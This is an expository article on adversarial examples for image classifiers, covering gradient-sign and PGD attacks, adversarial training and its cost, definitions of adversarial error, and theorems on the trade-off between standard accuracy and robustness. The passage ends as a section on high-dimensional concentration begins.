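# Adversarial robustness and standard accuracy: the trade-off theorems and the record of adversarial training

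## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". The best ones are neural networks, whose weights (internal numbers) come from training on many labelled images. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Modern networks do very well by that measure, but someone who knows the network can alter almost any image, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network labels it wrongly. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example.

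Adversarial training, the longest-lasting remedy, trains a network on images that an attack has already altered. It works in part, but the resulting network usually does worse on ordinary images. Since 2018 theorists have proved that in certain settings accuracy and robustness cannot both be high. It is a separate question whether those proofs explain the drop in accuracy that engineers see in real networks.

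### How the problem came to light

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took networks that classified images well and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, which measures how far the output is from that label. The search succeeded on every network and every image they tried. With AlexNet, a well-known photo classifier of the time, they turned correctly labelled photographs of various things into near-identical ones that the network labelled "ostrich".

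Ordinary sensitivity to noise could not explain this. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale scans of handwritten digits, the team added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, yet about half still received the right label. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The altered images also caused errors in networks that had not been used to make them. Changes computed against one small digit network caused errors on 20.3% of images in a second network of a different size, while somewhat larger random noise caused none. Some changes still transferred when the two networks had been trained on separate halves of the training data, so an attacker without access to a network can train a substitute and use it to make images that the target will sometimes misclassify.

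Attacks on learned classifiers already existed, but the new ones needed only very small changes to an image. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) traces the earlier attacks back to spam filtering and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently observing the same phenomenon.

### Why tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as "pockets" of image space that random sampling would almost never hit. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, and that any linear function with enough inputs has the same weakness.

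A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products, and picks the label from the sign of the total. Suppose an attacker may change every input number by at most ε. To lower the total as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. Each input then contributes a shift of ε times the absolute value of its weight, and all the shifts point the same way:

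$$\text{change in score} = \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where n is the number of inputs and m the average absolute weight. The largest single change stays at ε however big the image is, while the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

Some numbers help. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel. Scale them to run from 0 to 1, let ε be 8/255 (about 0.031), and let every weight have absolute value 0.05. One altered number moves the score by about 0.0016, which is nothing. All 3,072 together move it by about 4.8. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, an image with a score of 3 gets its correct label with 95% confidence. After the attack the score is −1.8, and the probability of the correct label has dropped to 14%. (Pixels already at full black or white leave the attacker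 slightly less room.)

Random noise of the same size has much less effect because pushes in random directions mostly cancel. If each input moves up or down by ε on a coin toss, the typical shift grows with the square root of n. Here that is about 0.09, roughly 55 times smaller than the coordinated shift, and the classifier's confidence hardly changes. This is why a network can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on a change too small to see.

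Goodfellow and colleagues tried the recipe on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People could still read the altered digits without difficulty, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. A neural network's weights don't give the direction of the attack directly, so the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient. It computes how the loss responds to each input number, keeps only the signs, and takes one step of size ε. At the same ε, it fooled one neural network on 89.4% of altered MNIST digits. It also produced the best-known picture in the field, of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon after an imperceptible change. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the picture.

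The linear explanation is not literally true of real networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means they apply a different linear function in each region of the input space. If the explanation held exactly, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that a network's response bends more along the attack direction than along a random direction. The arithmetic above still applies, because thousands of small coordinated changes can add up even when the response is not linear. But the gradient changes as the image is altered, so the stronger attacks recompute it at every step.

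### Threat models, budgets and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. The usual threat model limits the size of the change to a perturbation budget ε, measured in one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest entry in absolute value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 budget allows a few large changes or many small ones. Changing every value in a 3,072-number image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The strictest assumption about the attacker's knowledge is that the attacker has the network with all its weights (a white-box attack).

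Researchers use these budgets for convenience. Small ℓ∞ changes rarely alter what an image depicts, so robustness to them is a reasonable minimum requirement. However, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) notes that other researchers have studied rotations, shifts and smooth distortions, and that the right set of changes depends on the application.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after the worst permitted change that an attack can find. Nobody can check every permitted change to an image, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that one adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against the one-step gradient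 sign attack but 45.8% against a 20-step attack, with the same limits on the changes allowed. Because the measured figure depends on the attack, the field later settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as its common minimum test.

Most of the measurements come from three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, divided among 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution.

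### One round of adversarial training

The first version of adversarial training seemed to improve both accuracy and robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on an equal mix of ordinary loss and loss on gradient-sign examples, and its error on ordinary MNIST digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network trained the same way misclassified 17.9% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for an undefended network.

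Mądry and colleagues put the method in the form that nearly all later work uses. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. They asked for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here x is an image, y its label, L the loss, and S the set of permitted changes. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change δ in S that raises the loss most. The trainer then chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change, which is the outer minimization. If the inner maximum is small on every image, no permitted attack works, including those not yet invented.

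The inner problem has no exact solution for a neural network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is the gradient sign step repeated with smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. On CIFAR-10 the common settings are an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 10 steps of size 2/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained with these settings, and so did the experiments in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020); Mądry and colleagues had used 7 steps. One round goes as follows.

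1. The program draws a batch of training images with their labels.
2. It moves each image to a random starting point within the budget.
3. It runs the images through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
4. It moves each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then returns any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original, or outside the range of valid colours.
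5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has taken ten steps.
6. It computes the loss on the altered images, paired with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower it.

A colour value that starts at 120 on the 0-to-255 scale may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 127, the second takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. It stays there unless the gradient becomes negative, which moves it back down. Ten steps of 2 are enough to reach either end of the range from any starting point. The network changes slightly after each batch, so the program has to compute the attack again for the next one.

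This scheme could fail in two ways. First, PGD might find only mediocre attacks, and the network would then learn to resist nothing stronger. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which suggests that attacks using gradients will seldom find a much worse point, although rare ones may exist. Second, the weight update in step 6 might be wrong, because it treats the altered image as fixed even though the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the worst-case loss fell steadily during training, which is empirical support for the update.

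Adversarial training can fail if the inner loop uses an attack that requires little computation. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step attack at large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of examples that the attack produced but had no robustness against PGD.

The repeated attack steps make training slow. *Fast is better than free* (2020) estimates that N attack steps make training roughly N times slower. Bartoldson and colleagues give a more detailed estimate, using one forward pass of the network as the unit of computation. An ordinary training step takes about 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass that computes the gradients. An attack step takes about 2, since it needs gradients for the image only, so ten steps take 20. Another forward pass on the unaltered images adds 1, and a final update on altered and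 unaltered images together adds 6. The total is 27 units, nine times as many as an ordinary step. In the early years, most groups lacked the computing power to train this way on large datasets. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that 7-step training on CIFAR-10 took four days on one graphics processor, and that ImageNet had required large clusters. It proposes a faster method that uses each backward pass for both the attack and the weight update.

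### Two definitions of adversarial error

Up to now an attack has counted as successful when the network's label for the altered image differs from the original image's label. Theorists do not all use that rule. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what each author compares the network's new output with, and two of their categories matter for the theorems. Write h for the classifier, c for the true labelling, and B(x) for the ball around x, meaning all inputs within the budget. In the terms of Gourdeau and colleagues, the two error rates are:

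- constant-in-the-ball error, the probability that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x), so that the classifier fails to keep the original input's label throughout the ball;
- exact-in-the-ball error, the probability that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z), so that the classifier gets some altered input wrong by that input's own true label.

The constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball definitions can disagree about the same output. Suppose each input is a single shade of grey between 0 and 1, with the true label "light" above 0.5 and "dark" below, and an attacker can shift the shade by up to 0.03. If the attacker moves a test input from 0.51 to 0.48, a perfect classifier with its threshold at 0.5 outputs "dark". This is an error under the constant-in-the-ball definition, because the original input was light, but correct under the exact-in-the-ball definition, because 0.48 is dark.

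If the threshold is lowered to 0.47, the classifier outputs "light" for everything within 0.03 of 0.51, so it passes the constant-in-the-ball test on this input but fails the exact-in-the-ball test. It also mislabels an unaltered input of 0.49. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, robustness on one input therefore reduces standard accuracy on another, because the two inputs are close together but have different labels. Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme version in which the label is the parity of a string of bits. Flipping one relevant bit always changes the true label, so the true labelling has a constant-in-the-ball error of 100%, although its exact-in-the-ball error is zero.

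The two measures differ more as the attacker's budget grows. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that if the attacker can change any input into any other, the best classifier under the constant-in-the-ball measure gives every input the same label, while the best under the exact measure is the true labelling. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact measure for reasons like this, since they think an attack should count as successful only when it makes the classifier disagree with the truth. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) also adopts the exact measure, for problems where many inputs lie near the boundary between classes.

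In practice, benchmarks instead reuse each image's original label. Measuring exact-in-the-ball error requires a true label for every altered image, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes that those labels usually do not exist. The two definitions agree as long as no permitted change alters what the image truly shows. This condition mostly holds at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original label.

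The choice of definition also explains why some theorems appear to contradict each other. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in a certain setting a highly accurate classifier must be fragile. Other theorems, based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, derive fragility from a classifier's mistakes, so fewer mistakes can only help robustness. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that the first result uses the constant-in-the-ball definition and the others use the exact one.

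### From a possible conflict to an actual one

Mądry and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and it reached a standard accuracy of 95.2%. With adversarial training, the same architecture reached 87.3%, a drop of 7.9 percentage points. On MNIST, with a different network, the drop was 0.4 points.

One explanation is that the data distribution itself forces the trade-off. The Bayes classifier outputs the most probable label for every input under the true data distribution, so no classifier has a lower standard error. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution whose Bayes classifier is easy to attack, which shows that adversarial examples need not be a symptom of incomplete learning. The classifier uses all the evidence about the label, including evidence that an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget. In such a case, more data and better training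 would not remove the trade-off.

The obvious objection to the trade-off is that people label most of these images correctly and hardly notice the attacks, which suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues give two replies. First, machines beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle patterns that people ignore, so human accuracy may be below the level at which the conflict appears. Second, even if a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may still owe part of their accuracy to such patterns, and lose it when adversarial training stops them from using those patterns. The second reply weakens the case for an inherent trade-off, because if an accurate and robust classifier exists, the loss of accuracy comes from how current networks learn and not from the data.

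Other causes would produce the same drop. The network may be too small. Mądry and colleagues found that low-capacity networks that could learn the task well by ordinary training predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD. The amount of data also matters, and no single explanation easily fits its effect. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when there were more.

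A theorem about a constructed distribution proves that robustness and standard accuracy can conflict. It explains the 7.9-point drop on CIFAR-10 only if CIFAR-10 resembles that distribution in the respects the proof relies on, and if some of the drop would remain after larger networks, more data and better training had reduced it as far as possible.

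## Theorems in which the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras and colleagues built their distribution from one fairly reliable feature and a large number of weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a Gaussian random number with a mean of η times the label, where η is small:

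$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁. But an attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This shifts the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.87% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot flip the sign of x₁, because x₁ is always +1 or −1.

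### Why every accurate classifier is fragile here

So far this is a weakness of one classifier, the one that averages. Theorem 2.1 covers every classifier, whatever its form. If its standard accuracy is at least 1−δ, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε of at least 2η. To see why, call an input common if x₁ agrees with its label and rare if it doesn't.

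1. Let $e_c$ be the classifier's error rate on common inputs and $e_r$ its error rate on rare ones. Its standard error is $p\,e_c + (1-p)\,e_r$, which is at most δ by assumption.
2. The attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. A common input with label +1 started with x₁ = +1 and weak features centred on +η. It still has x₁ = +1, but its weak features now centre on −η. That is exactly how an unaltered rare input with label −1 looks.
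3. No classifier can tell these two apart. To be accurate it must answer −1 on the unaltered rare inputs, and it then gives the same answer on the altered common ones, where the label is +1. Averaged over both labels, it gets an attacked common input right only as often as it gets a rare input wrong, which is $e_r$. By the same reasoning it gets an attacked rare input right with probability $e_c$.
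4. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore $p\,e_r + (1-p)\,e_c$. Multiplying the standard error from step 1 by p/(1−p) gives $p\,e_r + \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,e_c$, which is at least as large, because p is at least one half. So the accuracy under attack cannot exceed pδ/(1−p).

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy. Rare inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier that errs on 1% of all inputs errs on at most a fifth of the rare ones. It can get at most that same fraction of attacked common inputs right, and 0.95 × 0.2 is 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% standard accuracy, and to 95% at 95% standard accuracy (δ = 0.05). A classifier that copies x₁ reaches this last limit, with 95% accuracy before and after any attack with ε below 1.

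More training data can't remove the trade-off, because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained. The bound applies even to the Bayes classifier, which in the example above adds up evidence as log-odds. The first feature contributes 2.9 units in either direction, and the weak features together contribute 18 on average, so the weak features nearly always determine the prediction. The Bayes classifier's standard accuracy is about 99.95%, which limits its robust accuracy to about 1%. Extra training data only brings an ordinary classifier closer to the Bayes classifier. A better robust feature would help, though. If x₁ always matched the label, a classifier could copy it and have perfect standard and robust accuracy.

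Theorem 2.2 gives the accuracy of a soft-margin support vector machine trained on this distribution. This is a linear classifier that penalises examples lying too near its boundary or on the wrong side of it. If p is at most 0.975, η is at least 4/√d, and training minimises the exact loss over the whole distribution, ordinary training gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives p for both. Under attack, the classifier's margin shrinks by ε times the sum of its absolute weights. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the margin on average, but the attack subtracts at least 2η, so the best weight for that feature in adversarial training is zero. In this model, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy because it discards features that predict the label. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the weights of a linear classifier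 for handwritten 5s and 7s.

### Robust error as a sum of two errors

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, described the conflict in terms of the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's label changes. An input can fail under attack because the classifier mislabels it to begin with, or because the classifier labels it correctly but a boundary lies within ε of it. These cases don't overlap, so

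$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}},$$

where $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the standard error, which they call natural error, and $R_{\text{bdy}}$, the boundary error, is the share of inputs in the second situation.

Applied to accuracies that Tsipras and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the sum looks like this:

| Training images | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
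|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 7.8% | 92.2% | 100.0% |
| Half unaltered, half attacked | 15.3% | 47.2% | 62.4% |
| Attacked only | 20.4% | 37.6% | 58.1% |

Adversarial training cut the boundary error by more than half but more than doubled the standard error. Training on a mix of adversarial and unaltered images gave intermediate values for both errors.

The equation does not imply a conflict, since both terms could be zero at once. Zhang and colleagues open with a picture of points in a plane for which ordinary and adversarial training both reach zero standard error on the training data, but adversarial training leaves more room around the points. Their second example shows that the terms can conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label flips every ε. The Bayes classifier labels every input correctly, so its standard error is zero. But every input lies within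 ε of a point where the label flips, so the classifier's boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard error and a robust error of 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

The classes in this example are closer together than the distance the attacker can move an input, and the data contain no noise or misleading features. The example depends entirely on the constant-in-the-ball definition of error, because every successful attack on the Bayes classifier moves the input into a stripe where the true label is different. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the same classifier has no error.

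Some theorists would therefore change the definition. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes an "adaptive" robust loss that requires a classifier to keep its label constant around an input only as far as a suitably chosen Bayes classifier does. The Bayes classifier's robust loss then equals its ordinary loss, and the conflict disappears. The paper acknowledges that this loss cannot be computed directly from data, because it depends on the unknown Bayes classifier, and proposes an empirical substitute. The more serious problem is that the definition is too permissive. It is reasonable for the stripes, where the attack really changes the class. But in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, it would not penalize a classifier for reversing its answer after 10,000 tiny shifts, even though the one feature that a person might notice has hardly moved.

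### The TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues turned their equation into a training method, TRADES. Counts of errors are hard to minimise directly, because they jump when an input crosses the boundary and stay flat elsewhere. TRADES replaces each count with a function φ, such as the logistic loss, that falls smoothly as its argument rises. With f(X) as the classifier's score, whose sign is its label, training solves

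$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{X' \in B(X,\varepsilon)} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The first term is small when the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly. The second is small when the classifier's scores on the original and the worst altered image have the same sign, and it doesn't involve the true label. The loss of Mądry and colleagues instead has a single term that pairs the altered image with its label. Keeping the terms separate lets the engineer use λ to balance accuracy against robustness. In the striped example, a very large λ leads to the Bayes classifier, and a very small λ leads to the classifier that always outputs "positive".

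Zhang and colleagues proved that a sum of this kind bounds the robust error from above, and that no tighter bound holds for every distribution and every classifier. They reported that their method reached a robust accuracy of about 57% against white-box attacks, compared with at most 47% for the defences in an earlier survey. Their entry based on the method won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 entries. These results are weak evidence about the cause of the trade-off, because a way to balance two aims is useful whenever current training cannot achieve both, whether the obstacle lies in the data or in the network.

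### Exact answers for Gaussian data

The striped line and the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues were both built to produce a conflict. Gaussian classes are a more neutral test, and simple enough to solve exactly. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, took two Gaussian clouds centred on μ and −μ, each with variance 1 in every direction. A share π of the data belongs to the cloud at μ. They proved that against an ℓ2 attacker with ε below the length of μ, no classifier of any kind has a lower robust error than

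$$\hat y(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(x^\top\mu\,\big(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|_2\big) - \tfrac{q}{2}\Big), \qquad q = \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

With ε = 0, this is the ordinary Bayes classifier. With a positive ε, it is the Bayes classifier for two clouds that have each moved a distance ε towards the other. The proof uses the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by ε in every direction. A flat boundary therefore exposes the fewest points to attack.

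If the classes are equally common, q is zero and the factor in front of x does not affect the sign. The Bayes classifier is then also the most robust one. The attack still causes errors, but maximizing robustness does not reduce standard accuracy.

Accuracy and robustness conflict when the classes are unequal in size. In an example that Dobriban and colleagues plot, μ has length 1, ε is 0.5, and the class at μ makes up 20% of the data. Their formulas give the Bayes classifier a standard accuracy of 88.8% and a robust accuracy of 79.2%, while the optimal robust classifier has 86.3% and 81.4%. The robust classifier gains a little robustness by moving its boundary into the smaller class. As a result, it labels only 35% of that class correctly on unaltered data, compared with 62% for the Bayes classifier. Unequal class sizes can't explain a conflict on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are the same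 size. But having more than two classes can also produce one. Dobriban and colleagues show a case with three clouds in a row, holding 35%, 30% and 35% of the data, in which a classifier that never predicts the middle class is more robust than the Bayes classifier.

Accuracy and robustness also conflict for balanced classes when some features are noisier than others. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the exact classifier weights when the features are independent. If feature i has mean μᵢ times the label and variance σᵢ², the Bayes classifier gives it the weight μᵢ/σᵢ². The optimal robust classifier in effect adds τ to every feature's variance, giving the weight μᵢ/(σᵢ² + τ), where τ grows with the attacker's budget.

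Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a second has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second is the better predictor because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, and the Bayes classifier gives it 40 times the weight of the first. This classifier has a standard accuracy of 98.7%, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 can reverse the second feature, and its robust accuracy is only 9.0%. At this budget τ is about 0.21, and the optimal robust classifier gives the second feature a little over half the weight of the first. Its robust accuracy is 79.6% and its standard accuracy is 85.5%, which is 13 points below that of the Bayes classifier, even with equal classes, two features and unlimited data. As in Theorem 2.2, the conflict arises because the better predictor has a mean small enough for the attacker to reverse.

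Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, found a similar conflict in predicting a number. The true value is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian features plus noise, and the attacker can change the features within an ℓ2 budget of ε. These changes move the prediction in proportion to the size of the weights, so the best defence is to shrink all the weights by the same factor. But the true weights give the best predictions on unaltered data, so any shrinking makes those predictions worse. When signal and noise are equally strong and ε is 0.5, the paper's formulas imply that the average squared error under attack is lowest with weights at about 52% of their true values. That error is then 14% lower than with the true weights, but the error on unaltered data is 23% higher.

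That result assumes infinite data. With finite data, Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarial training improves accuracy on ordinary inputs when the model has more parameters than there are training examples, and lowers it when examples are plentiful. In image networks, Tsipras and colleagues saw the effect change in the same direction as the training set grew.

### Nakkiran's objection

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) suggests that a classifier has to be more complex than an ordinary one to be both accurate and robust, and gives two constructions to show that this can happen. He rejects the idea that image data force a choice between accuracy and robustness, because people seem to classify images robustly.

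In the first, every feature equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. Adding up 40,000 such features gives a total of about 800 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 200, so the sum almost never has the wrong sign. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the total by 20,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has a substantial robust error here. For linear classifiers that add up some subset of the features, he also proves a trade-off that holds for some constant γ:

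$$\text{robust error} + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \ge 1.$$

Using more features makes the sum more accurate but also gives the attacker more to change. Every unaltered feature is exactly +1 or −1, so a classifier that rounds each one before adding undoes the attack completely. The data therefore do not force the trade-off, which is a property of linear classifiers.

Nakkiran concedes that rounding is a trick, and the second construction avoids it. Let z be a string of random bits and g a function of z that no fast program can compute noticeably better than by guessing. The label is g(z), and the input consists of z plus one extra number, ε times g(z), which reveals the label. A classifier that reads the extra number is perfect on unaltered data. An attacker with budget ε can erase that number, and the classifier then has to compute g from z, which takes time exponential in the length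 of z. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists, but it is far more complex than one that reads the extra number.

Nakkiran admits that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests replacing it with one that is merely hard for networks of a given size. This version predicts, as Theorem 2.1 does not, that a large enough network should lose no accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' finding that small networks collapse under adversarial training fits that prediction. But Nakkiran's constructions, like the one he criticises, prove only that such a distribution can exist. His reason for thinking that images resemble it is an assumption about human vision.

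### How far the robust boundary moves

A theorem from October 2026 appears to favour Nakkiran. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, allowed the classifier to be any division of the input space into two regions. They compared the Bayes classifier's region with that of a classifier that minimises robust error, using the Hausdorff distance (the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other). Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

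The two rates come from a trade-off between boundary length and mislabelled points. For small ε, the robust error is roughly the standard error plus ε times the length of the boundary, weighted by how much data lies along it. Shortening the boundary therefore reduces the second term. Suppose the Bayes boundary has a sharp corner and the robust classifier cuts it off to a depth r. This shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which lowers the second term by about εr, but it mislabels an area of about r². Near the boundary the two labels are almost equally likely, so mislabelling adds only about r to the standard error per unit area, or about r³ in total. The two effects balance when r is about √ε. A smooth boundary has no corners to cut, and it moves only by about ε.

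Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, including all those that Morris and colleagues allow. Only Theorem 2.2 concerns linear classifiers. Morris and colleagues describe the result as a conflict among linear classifiers, but a richer classifier would not escape it, so the difference between the two papers' results must have another explanation.

The new theorem measures how far the boundary moves. A small movement can change the label of many inputs if most of them lie close to the boundary, as they may in high dimensions. In the example with 10,000 weak features, changing each feature by 0.03 brings their average to zero for a typical input. Nearly all the data lies about 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm from the boundary of a classifier that averages the features, and the attacker's budget, ε, is 0.06. A boundary that moves by "order ε" could therefore pass most of the data.

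The theorem's constants depend on the data but not on ε. The theorem also requires both classes to have continuous densities, and the difference between those densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues has no density because x₁ takes only two values. Blurring x₁ slightly would give it one, but the guarantee would then be informative only for sufficiently small budgets, and how small would depend on the blurred distribution. Theorem 2.1 applies at budgets of 2η or more, where the attacker can make one class look like the other.

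These guarantees assume that training has access to the whole distribution. For a finite training set, the proof by Morris and colleagues uses about ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the dimension and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images at a budget of ε = 8/255, even the lower value of C gives a number with more than 6,900 digits, and the theorem guarantees nothing about any network trained so far. That many examples is sufficient for the proof, but fewer may be enough in practice, particularly if images occupy only a small part of the space.

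A month later, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, bounded the error itself instead of the distance, again with no restriction on the classifier. Their lower bound generalises the stripes. Wherever the more likely label changes and changes back, a classifier can ignore the change and make ordinary errors, or follow it and leave inputs within the attacker's reach. For a family of distributions with bounded densities, they calculated the worst-case robust error that remains even when the classifier is chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. If the probability of a label varies at a limited rate and is often close to one half, this remaining error can shrink as slowly as ε^0.75, so halving the budget removes only about 40% of it. They also proved that at some budgets a classifier with the best possible guarantee on standard error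 cannot have the best possible guarantee on robust error, so the trade-off persists even for unrestricted classifiers. The paper also cites work by Javanmard and Mehrabi showing that the trade-off is milder when the data has a hidden low-dimensional structure, as images may.

Each of these trade-off proofs uses a distribution chosen by the theorist or the worst one in a family, so none shows that natural images force a choice between accuracy and robustness. For instance, if all images of different classes were more than 2ε apart, some classifier would have neither standard error nor boundary error at a perturbation budget of ε. Both the stripes and the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would then be the wrong model for natural images.

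## Theorems in which high dimension makes every imperfect classifier vulnerable

The trade-off theorems assume a particular kind of data, such as data with thousands of weak features that an attacker can reverse. Another group of theorems, most of them from 2018, relies on a general fact about high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. If a set holds a noticeable share of the probability, almost every point lies close to it. So if a classifier misclassifies a noticeable share of inputs, almost every input lies close to a misclassified one.

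### A small cap on a high-dimensional sphere

A random point on the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. For large n, each coordinate is almost exactly Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Any direction can serve as an axis, so for any choice of pole, nearly all points lie close to the equator.

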